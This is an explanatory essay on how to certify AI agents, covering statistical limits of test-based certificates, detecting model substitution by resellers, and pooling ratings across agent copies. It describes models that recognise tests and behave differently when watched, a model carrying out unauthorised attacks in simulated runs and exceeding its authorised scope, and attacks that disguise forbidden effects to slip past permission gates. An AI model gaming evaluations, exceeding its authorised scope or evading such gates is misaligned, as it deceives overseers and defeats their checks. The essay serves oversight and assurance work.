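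To measure such misjudgements, the researchers ran 32 attacks that disguised forbidden effects. A gate that judged actions by name let through 75 per cent of them, and one that traced what a program touched as it ran let through none. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, blocking all 32 would support only a failure rate below about 9 per cent. But the researchers chose the attacks, and a real attacker would look for others. The researchers also say that nobody knows how to build a reliable gate for agents free to run any program.

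An unchanged hash would show the manufacturer that the operator hasn't signed wider limits, but not that the translations are still accurate, since the model may be entirely new. The gate also runs on the operator's computers, so the manufacturer needs other evidence that the gate is running at all.

### What a certificate based on tests supports

Suppose an assessor gives the translation agent 300 contracts and finds no serious mistake. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 1 per cent for that version of the agent, on contracts drawn from the same source, under the same conditions.

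Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so Hsu and colleagues call for repeated runs. But running an agent ten times on each of 30 contracts mainly shows whether it is consistent, because the test still covers only 30 contracts.

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share *k* of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise behaves as it does with customers. Passing all *n* tests then puts an upper limit of about 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *k*)) on its failure rate with customers. With 3,000 passes, the limit is 0.1 per cent if it recognises none of the tests and 1 per cent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises them all, the tests set no limit. The share *k* is hard to measure, and Hsu and colleagues list keeping benchmarks trustworthy in this situation as an unsolved problem.

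A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it, if it concludes that nothing it does there is real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that awareness of the simulation may have influenced the behaviour.

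OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra went beyond its authorised target in none of the cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct. But a certificate reading "stays within its authorised scope" could be based on either test, and the manufacturer would need to know which.

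A good test result also doesn't show which part of the agent produced the behaviour. Qin and colleagues taught two leading models an operator's rule and found that the rule made no difference in their tests, because the models already made reasonable choices without it. An assessor might credit the operator's instructions for conduct that comes from the model. If the operator changed models and kept the instructions, that conduct might disappear.

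### Is the named model really answering?

A certificate for a particular model is useful only if the agent runs on that model. Many companies resell access to models made by others, and they can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of 17 such services in which 45.8 per cent of the tested access points failed an identity check. One had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. The 17 services are not a sample of the whole market, and we can infer little from them about customers who buy directly from a model's maker.

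*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes of a mismatch other than fraud. Qin and colleagues add that providers retire and replace models on their own schedules, so the model offered under the same name can change without anyone breaking a promise. The translation agent's operator might be as unaware of the change as its customers.

The resulting uncertainty is greatest when only some requests go to the substitute. If a reseller diverts 10 per cent, a customer who sends 200 test requests will get about 20 answers from the wrong model, and no single answer will prove it. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for this case:

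1. The tester calculates how likely the named model would have been to write each answer.
2. The tester adjusts for honest differences that affect the whole batch, such as a setting that makes the wording more varied.
3. The tester counts the answers that still look unusual, and compares the number with a threshold from answers that the real model produced on the tester's own computers.

When *API-TAIL* set competing tests to tolerate the same honest differences, those tests could not detect 10 per cent substitution at all from 200 requests. The tester must be able to run the model, so the method suits models with published weights, such as the Qwen and Gemma models in the study.

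Honest providers can also fail these tests. *AgentProv* found that a provider's own added instructions can change the style of the answers enough to make the right model look like the wrong one. It therefore examines which tools a model chooses in set situations, and this method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tested. If the survey of resellers relied on the style of answers, some of the failures it reported may have been false alarms.

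Researchers use "fingerprint" for both hashes and recognisable habits in a model's output, though the two behave differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that developers design output fingerprints to survive later training, so they can prove where a model came from. A customer who wants to know whether the model has changed instead needs a test that detects small alterations.

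Output fingerprints can also spread from one model to another. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies resellers that switch models in the middle of a conversation. The substitute picks up some of the first model's recognisable patterns from the earlier text, so a switch later in the conversation is easier to hide. The paper proposes giving the official model the same conversation and comparing its answers with the reseller's.

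Any test of this kind can miss a substitute model that gives the same answers. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 24 questions about staying within limits, and the two models gave identical answers. A longer test might have told them apart. The substitution might not matter to a customer who cares only about the behaviour tested, but the models could differ in any behaviour the test didn't cover.

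The purchasing agent has less to go on than any of these testers because it sees only finished translations, which the instructions, tools and memory have already affected. It has to rely on the operator or on an issuer with access to the system. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes tying a running agent cryptographically to its model, and Qin and colleagues also think that only cryptography or hardware can provide proof that holds up against suppliers who learn to pass the tests. For example, a processor could sign a hash of the software it has loaded. This would establish which model is running, but the manufacturer would still need test results or ratings for that model.

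### Can ratings of many copies be pooled?

Suppose 1,000 customers each use their own copy of the translation agent once, and 970 are satisfied. For a copy with one good rating, the estimated chance of satisfying a customer is only 2/3. If all the copies have the same weights, instructions and tools and do similar work, we can reasonably pool their ratings, which gives 971/1,002, or about 0.97. This is an advantage over human translators, because operators can copy software exactly, while we learn little about one human translator from the ratings of another.

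*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a system that gives each agent one standard identity so that ratings from separate users can be combined. Any such system needs a rule for when two copies count as the same agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns that there is no certain way to distinguish thousands of structurally identical agents. Without one, an operator could also blame a bad job on somebody else's copy.

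Pooling ratings works well for mistakes that occur at random, such as an occasional wrong word, but badly for faults that affect every copy at once. Suppose a problem at the model's provider ruins all translations on certain days. A thousand ratings from one day would be almost no evidence of how often such days occur. It takes about 300 days without the problem to support the claim that it occurs on fewer than 1 in 100 days, whether the agent has one customer a day or a thousand.

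Copies can also share weaknesses that no one has found yet. If an attacker discovers a sentence that makes one copy reveal its memory, the same sentence will probably work on the others. Even a long clean record from before the discovery can't then be used to predict what happens next.

Shared faults also weaken second opinions. Suppose the manufacturer has two agents translate each contract and compares the results, and each agent misreads 5 per cent of difficult clauses. If their mistakes are independent, both misread 0.25 per cent of those clauses. If they run on the same model and always misread the same clauses, both misread 5 per cent, and the manufacturer finds none of the errors by comparing the translations. An auditor that uses the same model to check the agent's work has the same problem.

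Which ratings to pool depends on what caused the failure. If an agent misreads clauses, the most relevant evidence comes from agents with the same model and similar instructions, even if other firms run them. If documents are left undeleted, the same operator's other agents provide the most relevant evidence, whatever models they use. To be useful for both kinds of failure, a rating would have to record the model version, the settings and the operator at the time of the job, but customers often know only the agent's name.

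Large firms already have this problem internally. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on a single internal platform. A faulty entry in a platform's shared list of tools could affect all of the platform's agents without appearing in any agent's own Profile. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate Profile for the platform, covering the limits it enforces on all its agents. If one agent got past those limits, the platform's Profile and those of all the agents that depended on it would become void, including the Profiles of agents with clean records.
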